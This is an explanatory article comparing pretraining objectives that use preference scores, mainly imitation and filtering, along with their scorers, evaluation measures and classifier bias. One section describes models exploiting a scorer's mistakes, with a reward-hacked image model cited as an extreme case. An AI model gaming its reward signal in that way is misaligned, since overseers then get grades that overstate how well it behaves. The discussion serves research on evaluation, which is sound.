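# Pretraining language models with human preference scores: the main objectives compared

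## Imitation and preference scores

Pretraining with human feedback is a family of methods for training language models in which a score for each piece of text changes what the model learns from it. The score represents how acceptable people would find the text. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and can use them to generate new text. Developers normally begin with pretraining, a long stage that fits the model to a very large corpus and produces a *base model*. Shorter stages, together called *post-training*, then turn the base model into an assistant.

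Developers usually introduce preferences about what a model should produce only in post-training. Researchers have tried to introduce them in pretraining through filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood, loss masking, reward weighting, and reinforcement learning on the model's own continuations. All of these methods depart from one standard objective, which is described first.

### What ordinary pretraining optimises

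A language model works on *tokens*, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the name DEEPSEEK can be split into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats.

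During pretraining the text already exists, so the correct next token is always known. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability the model gives to that token. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in the training corpus.

Training maximises the log-likelihood. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of the whole text is the product, 0.01. Its natural logarithm is about −4.6, which is also the sum of the three tokens' logarithms (−0.7, −1.6 and −2.3). The logarithm is used because sums are easier to work with than products of thousands of small numbers.

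Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five alternatives to this objective, using models with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion training tokens. They cut each document $x$ into *segments* $x^1, x^2, \ldots$, where a segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code. The log-likelihood then becomes a double sum, over segments and over the tokens inside each segment:

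$$\log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i_j \mid \text{all earlier tokens}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $x^i_j$ is token $j$ of segment $i$. In ordinary pretraining, the total is the same wherever the text is cut into segments. The cuts matter for most of the alternatives, which change the terms for only some segments.

The standard name for this objective is maximum likelihood, but *imitation* describes it better. It weights every token equally, regardless of whether the sentence is true, kind or legal to publish.

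### Why a perfect imitator copies the bad parts too

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

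Suppose 4% of the documents in a corpus contain an insult, while a model produces an insulting document only 1% of the time, and ignore every other difference between them. The divergence of the model from the corpus is

$$0.04 \ln\frac{0.04}{0.01} + 0.96 \ln\frac{0.96}{0.99} \approx 0.026$$

Order matters: starting from the model's distribution instead gives about 0.017.

Maximising log-likelihood over a corpus minimises the KL divergence of the model from the corpus, because the average loss equals this divergence plus a fixed amount that depends only on how unpredictable the corpus is. The model in the example insults people less often than its training text does, and this difference adds 0.026 to its loss. The added loss disappears only when the model insults people in 4% of documents, the same rate as in the corpus.

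A derivation by Kalai and colleagues explains this pressure. They multiply the model's probability for every text in some set by a factor $s$, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. At $s = 1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is the model's total probability for the set minus the corpus's. In the insult example that is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. Because the derivative is negative, raising $s$ lowers the loss, so training pushes the probability of insults back up until it matches their rate in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to texts whose probability exceeds a threshold, but the algebra works for any set, such as insults, home addresses or buggy functions. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

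Real models imitate imperfectly, and developers often sample from them in ways that favour likely tokens, which shifts the rates, but the prediction still roughly holds. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.2% of the texts generated by an unmodified GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, scored above 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompts were harmless. The output rate alone is not enough to establish that the corpus caused the toxicity.

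For that one has to vary the corpus, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed quantity of cleaned web text plus a growing share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 31.15 with no 4chan text and 46.08 when it made up 10% of the corpus. (The clean model's score is hardly low, but the prompts were chosen to be difficult.)

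Prompts matter because the model produces what would probably follow similar text in the corpus. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) gives a toxicity probability of 98.41% for Gemma 7B, a Google model, on toxic prompts, while harmless prompts generally led to harmless continuations across the models tested. A post summarising the 2023 experiments, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, explains that a language model given buggy Python tends to continue with more buggy Python, even though the user wants working code, because bad code follows bad code in the corpus. Some failures of this kind get worse as models become better predictors.

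Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model will state some falsehoods even when its corpus contains none, so not all bad output is copied. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Scoring the training text can't remove these errors, because they aren't in it. The case for preference scores is strongest for things the model picks up directly from the text, such as abuse, private data and sloppy code.

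### Where the score comes from

To treat good and bad text differently, the training procedure needs a *scorer*, a program that takes a segment $x^i$ and returns a number $R(x^i)$, the *preference score*. More acceptable segments get higher scores. Papers usually call the scorer a reward function or a reward model, terms borrowed from reinforcement learning.

The phrase "human feedback" slightly overstates people's role here. Korbak and colleagues used 1.95 million documents for their experiments on prose, and programs did all the scoring. Human judgement was involved only indirectly, and how indirectly varied between their three tasks.

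To score text for offensive language, the researchers used Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments labelled for toxicity. A sentence's preference score is minus the probability, according to Detoxify, that the sentence is toxic. People labelled the comments, but the scores used in pretraining are the classifier's predictions of how people would judge sentences they never saw. Because Detoxify was trained mostly on short comments, the researchers split documents into sentences before scoring them.

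The score for Python code came from fixed rules, not a learned model. A program called pycodestyle checks each line against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, and the score is minus the number of violations per character. PEP 8 reflects the preferences of the people who wrote it, but pycodestyle only checks whether code follows the rules, so a line can satisfy all of them and still compute the wrong answer.

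The score for personal information uses the tool Scrubadub, which finds email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers with hand-written patterns, and names of people, places and organisations with a trained recogniser. The score is minus the number of matches per character. Naming a capital city therefore lowers a sentence's score, though it probably doesn't violate anyone's privacy.

What people think of a text can differ from what a classifier trained on their opinions predicts, and from what a hand-written rule detects. A model trained on preference scores can only be as good as the scorer, and a low rate of "toxic" output means a low rate according to a particular program. The scores also depend on whose preferences they represent. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) says he means the preferences of the system's designers, and sets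 aside the question of how to choose them.

A method can use a scorer's output directly or compare it with a threshold. It can also insert the result into the training text as a *label token*, a special token such as "good" or "bad" that marks how the next segment scored.

One small example will serve for all the methods. Imagine a post on a cycling forum with three sentences:

| Segment | Text | Toxicity probability | Preference score |
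|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cable frays where it enters the housing. | 0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| 2 | Anyone who missed that is a worthless idiot. | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| 3 | Replace the cable and the housing together. | 0.0003 | −0.0003 |

The text and numbers are invented. Imitation does not use the last two columns and trains on all three sentences in the same way. The other objectives differ in how they treat the middle sentence.

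### Imitate first, correct later

Developers usually leave pretraining as it is and correct the base model afterwards. In supervised finetuning, they continue training on a small set of examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two responses, and developers train a reward model so that the difference between its scores for the two responses predicts the choice. They then train the language model on its own responses to maximize the reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the model it started as. Korbak explains that without this penalty, the best strategy is to put all probability on the single text with the highest reward.

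This is still the standard order. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a technical report on the model, Anthropic describes pretraining followed by post-training towards an assistant whose behaviour fits a published statement of values, with hired workers supplying some of the preference choices. Developers today also filter web text before pretraining on it. In its system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), OpenAI reports filtering its data to reduce personal information and using safety classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of harmful content. This filtering is already a crude preference score, but it is applied before training, and the model learns to imitate all the text that passes.

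Post-training helps. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* found that Mistral 7B Instruct, which was finetuned to follow instructions, produced fewer toxic outputs than its base model. But in 2023 Korbak and colleagues argued that pretraining a model first and correcting it afterward is the wrong order. They noted that large models resist forgetting their training data, and that this resistance grows with size, so finetuning has to undo habits built up over most of pretraining. Filtering a finished model's output doesn't solve the problem either, because even the best filters miss a good deal.

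The researchers also rejected deleting all objectionable text before pretraining, because doing so makes the model less capable, and less varied data can make it less robust and more biased. They concluded that pretraining should incorporate preferences but keep the objectionable text in the corpus, so that a model can learn from it without learning to produce it.

The argument that good behaviour is easier to learn than bad behaviour is to forget is the weaker one. According to the post about the 2023 experiments, which calls this the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", strong evidence for it is missing. Earlier studies found that models retain old data while learning a new task, but this may not hold when finetuning against bad behaviour, which rewards forgetting. Korbak and colleagues directly tested finetuning after imitation and found that it did worse than using feedback from the start, but they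 tested this only in 124-million-parameter models.

Li and colleagues found that a model trained on 10% 4chan text was at first more toxic than one trained on clean text. But when they steered both models, shifting internal activations away from toxicity during generation, the 4chan model was less toxic, scoring 20.09 against 24.83 at the weakest setting. This supports keeping bad text in the corpus. It also suggests that, at least for toxicity in a one-billion-parameter model, correction after plain imitation can work better than the forgetting argument implies.

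### Weighing cleaner text against capability

A comparison of objectives needs to measure capability as well as behaviour, because a useless model can still behave well. For example, a model that outputs only full stops produces no insults. For behaviour, Korbak and colleagues used the *misalignment score*, which is the negative of the preference score averaged over text that the model generates. Their main proxy for general capability was KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. Lower is better on both. They acknowledge that the second measure is biased. GPT-3 was itself trained to imitate text, including insults, so a model that produces fewer insults can diverge further from it without being less capable.

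With two measures there is often no single best method. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of methods that no other method beats on one measure without losing on the other. Take four imaginary models:

| Model | Misalignment score | KL from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.30 |

Model B has lower misalignment and lower divergence than C, so there is no reason to choose C. The other three models are on the Pareto frontier. Moving from A to B cuts misalignment sevenfold and adds 0.05 of divergence. Moving from B to D only halves the remaining misalignment and adds three times as much divergence, which might still be worthwhile if a single bad output would do enough harm.

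## How the objectives were compared: tasks, models and measures

In 2023 Korbak and colleagues pretrained 18 models, one for each combination of six objectives and three tasks. The objectives were imitation, filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood and two forms of reward weighting. Within a task, every model had the same architecture, text source and token budget, so differences between them should mostly come from the objective.

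The models used the architecture of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, and their 124 million parameters started from random values. They were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the best amount for a model of that size according to scaling laws published in 2022. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* reports a corpus of over 10 trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5, more than 3,000 times as many, so the comparison ranks objectives for very small models.

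For toxicity and personal information, the researchers took 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of varied English text. For code, they took 1.5 million Python files from a cleaned collection of GitHub projects. Each set contained 3.32 billion tokens.

The researchers kept GPT-2's original settings except for the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is how many stretches of text each update averages over. They tuned both for every pairing of task and objective, aiming for low training loss. Most of the alternatives to imitation also have their own settings, such as the threshold that separates good segments from bad. The researchers chose these using misalignment score and KL from GPT-3, the two main measures they then used to compare the objectives. This gave the alternatives a small advantage, because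 imitation has no such setting to choose.

However, the tuning may have hurt reward weighting. On toxicity, the researchers chose a batch size of 64 for imitation and 1,024 for both forms of reward weighting. Because all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, the reward-weighted ones received about one sixteenth as many updates. The researchers chose the larger batch because it gave a lower training loss, but that doesn't guarantee it gave the best model.

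### Three tasks and their scorers

| Task | Training text | Segment | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents | Sentence | Probability of toxicity according to Detoxify |
| Personal information | 1.95 million documents | Sentence | Scrubadub detections per character |
| Python style | 1.5 million files | Line | pycodestyle violations per character |

The researchers used the "unbiased" version of Detoxify, which its developers trained on comments assembled to study false alarms on comments that mention identity groups. A comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The classifier is built on a 124-million-parameter language model, the same size as the models it helped to train.

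The researchers scored training documents one sentence at a time but scored each generated text as a whole. In the cycling post from the previous section, the insult has a toxicity probability of 0.85, but the average over the three sentences is only 0.28. Detoxify might score the whole post much closer to 0.85, since one insult is enough to make a comment toxic. The training and evaluation scores therefore aren't quite on the same scale, even though they come from the same program.

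Scrubadub's patterns also cover postal addresses, US social security numbers, vehicle plates, dates of birth, web addresses and login details. Dividing the number of detections by the text's length has odd effects. "Marie Curie worked in Paris." has 28 characters and two detections, a person and a place, so its misalignment score is 0.071. An email address in a 200-character sentence gives a score of only 0.005, and a sentence that reveals a neighbour's illness without naming her scores zero.

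In Python, the line `x,y=5,6` breaks PEP 8's spacing rules and `x, y = 5, 6` follows them, though both do the same thing. Some rules, such as the one requiring two blank lines before a function, depend on the surrounding lines, so a line's score can depend on text outside it.

The Hugging Face page for the scored toxicity corpus lists its annotations as machine-generated. Each document in the corpus has a list of segments, a list of scores and an average score. All the objectives can use files in this format, so the researchers only had to score the text once.

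### Measuring behaviour

To obtain a misalignment score, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each model, scored them and took the average. They gave the model no prompt, only the marker that separates documents, followed by the "good" label for models with conditional training. (They tested adversarial prompts separately.)

The sampling favoured likely tokens in two ways. A *temperature* of 0.7 raises every token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales, which makes likely tokens likelier. *Nucleus sampling* with a cut-off of 0.9 then keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The temperature changes these to about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The first two now add up to 0.95, so the sampler never picks the third. If that token begins an insult,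 the misalignment score won't reflect it. People often sample from models this way, so the score is relevant to ordinary use, but it doesn't measure everything a model has learned.

An average also doesn't show how the bad text is distributed. An average score of 0.01 could mean that one text in a hundred is certainly toxic, or that every text has a 1% chance of being toxic. The researchers therefore also reported the expected maximum score among 25 samples and the share of samples above a threshold. Chance has a larger relative effect on the average as scores fall. If a classifier gave every text either 0 or 1, an average of 0.001 would mean that about four texts out of 4,096 scored 1, and a second draw could easily contain two or seven.

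### Measuring capability

The main proxy for capability compares the model with GPT-3. The researchers drew $N = 4{,}096$ texts of at most 64 tokens from GPT-3, this time without favouring likely tokens, and calculated

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT3}}, \pi_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT3}}(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}, \qquad x_n \sim p_{\text{GPT3}}$$

Here $p_{\text{GPT3}}(x_n)$ is the probability GPT-3 gives to text $n$, and $\pi_\theta(x_n)$ is the probability the small model gives it. For toxicity and personal information, they used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For Python, they replaced it with a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's model for code. For models trained with conditional training, they put the "good" label before each text and, for code, also before each line.

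The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the formula splits into two averages:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log p_{\text{GPT3}}(x_n) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log \pi_\theta(x_n)$$

The researchers reused the same texts for every model, so the left-hand average is the same for all models on a task. The models' ranking therefore depends only on the right-hand average, which is the average log-likelihood each model assigns to GPT-3's text. The imitation objective maximises the same quantity on the corpus, so the measure favours models trained by imitation.

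How much does a model lose by being better behaved? Suppose 2% of GPT-3's texts contain an insult, and another model matches GPT-3 perfectly except that only 0.02% of its texts do. The divergence is

$$0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.0002} + 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.9998} \approx 0.073$$

Each further tenfold cut in insults adds about 0.046 to the divergence, which would be infinite for a model that gave insults a probability of zero. These increases don't measure whether the model can answer a question or follow an argument. The divergence is still useful for detecting serious damage. The researchers found that it responded to the worst failures, such as endless repetition and a loss of variety, and that using InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 finetuned to follow instructions, gave very similar results.

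The researchers measured KL from GPT-3 and also used tests that have right answers. In one of these, LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage. They ran it on the toxicity and personal-information models without further training, and recorded accuracy and *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns the right word a lower probability.

The researchers tested the Python models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with test cases. Its measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes the tests. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently 1% of the time, pass@10 is 9.6% and pass@100 is 63%. The researchers reported pass@10 and pass@100 because a model this small rarely succeeds on a single attempt. A model that always writes the same program gains nothing from extra attempts, so pass@100 partly measures variety. HumanEval also checks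 whether the code works, which the Python task's scorer does not do.

The researchers used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes judging grammar, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. They added a small classification layer to each toxicity and personal-information model, finetuned it on each task separately, repeated this three times and averaged the test scores. They left out the Python models, which were trained on little ordinary prose.

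GLUE involves no text generation, so it measures what a model learned about language in pretraining, not what it tends to write. A model could learn a lot from abusive text without producing any. The researchers tuned the finetuning settings on the imitation model from the toxicity task and reused them for all the others, which may slightly favour imitation here too.

Finally, they measured diversity on 2,048 samples from each model. The *entropy* of the tokens is high when a model uses many different tokens and low when it mostly uses a few. The proportion of distinct tokens within a sample falls when the model repeats itself. Both measures are necessary because a model that writes the same fluent sentence every time repeats nothing within a sample, but its output has low entropy.

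### Training and grading with the same scorer

Korbak and colleagues state in the notes to their code that the same scorer guided training and graded the results. This is the biggest weakness of the design, because a model that learns the scorer's mistakes will get a better grade than it deserves.

A scorer might detect crude insults but miss polite ones. If 3% of the documents in a corpus contain a crude insult and another 1% contain a polite one, a model that imitates the corpus will insult people in 4% of its texts but score 0.03. A model that learns to avoid everything the scorer penalizes will get a perfect score of zero, though 1% of its texts will still be insulting. Its score would still be zero if that share rose to 3%.

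*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tested a range of toxicity classifiers and found that all were poor at recognising toxic text without obviously toxic words.

How far a model can exploit such mistakes depends on how it is trained. In his thesis, Korbak notes that certain inputs can fool a reward model, and that a language model optimised against it can find them. *MEND* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for image models, reports an extreme case in which training on an automatic judge of beauty raised that judge's score from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other evaluator's score collapsed. The image model was rewarded for its own images, so it could find mistakes nobody had seen before.

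None of the five alternatives in the 2023 comparison scores the model's own text during training, so the only scorer mistakes the model can learn are those made on the existing corpus, such as the polite insults above. This makes a collapse like the one in *MEND* much less likely, but it doesn't make the grades independent.

In the 2023 comparison, every misalignment score comes from the scorer used in training. A separate scorer would show how large the problem is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes the gap between the training scorer's grade and a held-out scorer's grade as a measure of how far a model has exploited the training scorer. Later work often includes such a check. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), on job search, used a Qwen model as the judge in training and a larger Llama model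 as the main judge of the results. *UniDetox* (2025), which tests a detoxification method for language models, still relies on Detoxify but adds results from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw.

### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

An independent classifier would not resolve the question if classifiers share the same faults. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) distinguishes how well a scorer judges individual segments from how well it ranks whole systems, and notes that a scorer good at one is not always good at the other. The 2023 comparison needed a scorer that was good at both, because training depended on the scores of single sentences and evaluation on the ranking of models.

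Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) provide evidence on both counts in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by several methods, then scored samples with the Perspective API classifier and had at least three people rate each one. When scores were averaged over each model, methods that lowered the classifier's toxicity score generally also lowered the human one. This supports using the classifier to detect large differences between objectives.

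The classifier was less reliable for individual samples. After strong detoxification, most of the texts it scored as very likely to be toxic were false positives, and many of these mentioned identity groups. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues also point out that these classifiers were trained on online comments, not on language model output, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave something that looks like a swear word. The 2023 samples also had a maximum length, so they could have been cut off in the same way.

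False alarms make a model look worse than it is, while missed insults make it look better, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A large drop in the misalignment score probably reflects a real improvement, but a difference between two very low scores may be due more to the classifier's errors than to the models.

Some false alarms are related to dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites work from 2019 in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to label it offensive, so part of the bias was in the training labels. The review also cites a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English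 as toxic.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English through toxic-bert, a classifier from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. He assumed that every tweet was harmless, and a program had assigned the dialects, so differences in content could explain some of the gap. He also did not test the newer Detoxify models, including the one designed to reduce bias, which the 2023 comparison used. Whether that model has the same problem is unknown, but it may, since most of the corrections tested in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* reduced false alarms on African American English only slightly.

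A gap between dialects in a classifier's toxicity scores may not appear in human ratings. Welbl and colleagues prompted their models with tweets in African American English and in another dialect. In 25 attempts per prompt, the unfiltered model produced at least one text that the classifier called toxic for 72% of the African American English prompts and 59% of the others. After strict filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%. People who rated 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect found similar levels of toxicity in both dialects.

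Scorer bias matters more when the scorer is used in pretraining as well as evaluation. If it gives harmless sentences in some dialect high toxicity scores, training teaches the model to avoid that dialect, and evaluation with the same scorer then shows an improvement. The 2023 capability tests would not reveal the problem, because none of them reports results by dialect.

### Scorers that never learned from preferences

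Of the three scorers, only Detoxify learned from people's judgements of what is acceptable. The three tasks therefore test whether an objective can lower a given score without damaging the model, but not whether the score matches what people want.

Collecting more human judgements would help, though people often disagree. Korbak cites two projects that trained language models on human preferences, in which the judges agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

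Using pycodestyle for both training and grading is much less of a problem, because the task is to write code that follows PEP 8 and pycodestyle checks those rules directly. HumanEval tests whether the code also works. The personal information task has no comparable test, so a model that never mentioned a person or a place would get an excellent score even though it would be useless for tasks such as writing a history of France.

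## Filtering: dropping documents that score badly

The simplest way to use a preference score is to delete the text that scores badly and train on the rest in the ordinary way. Korbak and colleagues did this with whole documents. They took the average preference score of a document's segments, written $\bar{R}(x)$ here, and kept the document only if that average was above a cut-off $t$. The objective is therefore the ordinary log-likelihood multiplied by a switch $k(x)$:

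$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = k(x)\,\log \pi_\theta(x), \qquad k(x) = 1 \text{ when } \bar{R}(x) > t \text{ and } 0 \text{ when it is not}$$

Filtering trains the model on the ordinary log-likelihood objective, using only documents that clear the threshold. The model still learns by imitation, but from a cleaner corpus, and nothing pushes it away from the deleted text. If 4% of documents contain an insult and the filter removes three quarters of those, one in 97 of the remaining documents contains one, and a model that imitates them perfectly will insult people in about 1% of its texts.

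Every model in the 2023 comparison had the same token budget, so the researchers repeated the remaining text to make up for what was deleted. If a filter keeps half of the text, the model trains on that half twice. The filtered model gets as many updates as it would have without filtering, but on less varied text.

The three sentences in the cycling post have an average toxicity of 0.28. Korbak and colleagues chose a toxicity threshold equivalent to an average of 0.00078, so filtering drops the whole post, including the two harmless sentences about a cable. Even if all the sentences besides the insult were as clean as those two, the post would need about 1,600 sentences to bring its average down to the threshold. That is far longer than the average document in the corpus, which had about 1,700 tokens.

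### What the threshold controls

A stricter threshold catches more of the bad text, but a smaller share of what it removes is bad. Korbak and colleagues set theirs at a percentile of the document scores, so it removes the same share of documents however good or bad the corpus is. For personal information, the threshold is roughly one detection per 3,500 characters, so the filter would probably remove a page of history that names two kings and a city.

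To compare filtering thresholds, Welbl and colleagues trained their 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large corpus of web text, after removing documents that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. They then counted how often the same classifier rated at least one of 25 samples toxic.

| Documents removed | Share of documents kept | Toxic at least once, no prompt | Toxic at least once, toxic prompt |
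|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 41% |

Perspective API's scores are meant to be probabilities, so a document that scores 0.06 has about a 94% chance of being harmless, but the strictest filter still deletes it. This filter removed 78% of C4's documents, although only 0.6% score 0.5 or higher, so most of the documents it removed were probably harmless.

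### Documents, sentences or tokens

Some of this waste comes from deleting whole documents. A sentence-level filter would remove only the insulting sentence from the cycling post and keep the advice. A token-level filter could also keep the words "Anyone who missed that is", but it would need a scorer that can judge single tokens in context.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, built such a scorer and compared the two extremes. They wanted to stop models from learning dangerous knowledge, but their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have any. So they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

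Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford first used a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activations into interpretable features. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then spread the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activations, so it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". This took too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so they trained a small classifier on the results that uses the text on both sides of each token.

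They tested two ways of dropping a token. The first leaves it in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it, which is a form of loss masking. The second also replaces the token with a placeholder, which hides the medical content completely but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

One study compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on corpora with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed. When the two methods worsened the prediction of medical text equally, token filtering worsened the prediction of biology text less.

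The gap was much larger in their biggest models. Rathi and Radford calculated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with medical tokens replaced, it would need less than 1/7,000 of the compute they had used. To match the model trained with document filtering, it would need about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

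Those figures come from prediction loss, which token filtering changes directly, so question-answering tests are better evidence of lost ability. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects.

The result depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier if the model is large enough to learn what it needs from the remaining text, but it somewhat reduces performance on everything else. Token-level labels were less essential, since classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse at filtering single tokens. This is encouraging for preference scores, which usually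 come per sentence. It is much less clear whether token filtering would work as well for toxicity as it did for medicine.

### What else disappears with the bad text

The model Welbl and colleagues trained with their strictest filter predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests last-word prediction, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Part of the higher loss is intended, since a model that rarely produces toxic text should be bad at predicting it. Loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, but it also rose by 7% on the least toxic ones, which is an unwanted side effect. People who rated the model's samples hardly noticed a difference in grammar or coherence.

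The effect of filtering on performance depends on which text is removed, not only on how much. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently curated corpora, finetuned them and tested them on tasks that included question answering. Filtering out toxic documents reduced toxic output but made the models worse at the tasks. Filtering out low-quality documents improved performance even though it also left less text, but it increased toxic output. In their data, documents with high toxicity scores were on average better written than those with low scores, and books were both the most toxic source and among the best written, so a toxicity filter also removes a lot of good prose.

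Filtering also worsens the model's predictions more for some groups of people than for others. Before filtering, Welbl and colleagues' model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering increased both losses, but the increase was larger for women. Among the ethnic groups they tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. The model was already worse at predicting African American English, which made up only 0.07% of documents in C4, and filtering widened that gap.

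Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in a version of GPT-2 that they detoxified after pretraining. One method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in the dialect they call White-Aligned English, and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues blame biased labels like those described in the previous section, and the fact that much real abuse is aimed at minorities, which leads classifiers to associate the groups' names with toxicity. They did not test filtering before pretraining, but one of their methods, finetuning only on non-toxic text, relies on the same labels in much the same way.

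These studies date from 2021 and used old classifiers. A less biased scorer would do less of this damage, but a model may still fail to recognise what it has never seen. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text, even after finetuning on that task. In Welbl and colleagues' study, strict filtering modestly lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) of a toxicity classifier trained on the model's internal representations, from 0.78 to 0.73. This matters for any later correction that relies on the model's own ability to identify toxic text.

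### Adding bad text on purpose

Because of this last drawback, Li and colleagues proposed putting more toxic text into pretraining to help post-training. They raised the share of 4chan posts in their corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained on each mixture twice. The full corpus ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

A small experiment motivated the idea. Neural networks often represent a concept as a direction in their internal activations, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues trained tiny models on several kinds of artificial sequence and varied how common one kind was. The rarer it was, the more its direction overlapped with the others. So if toxicity is rare in the corpus, pushing a model away from toxicity should also disturb unrelated abilities.

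The billion-parameter models fit this account. Simple classifiers that detect toxicity from the activations were slightly but reliably more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The researchers steered the models by shifting the activity of the 30 most informative attention heads, components that carry information between tokens. They measured toxicity on prompts from ToxiGen, which concerns 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much damage steering did. Each cell below gives the result for the clean model, then for the model with 10% 4chan text.

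| Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

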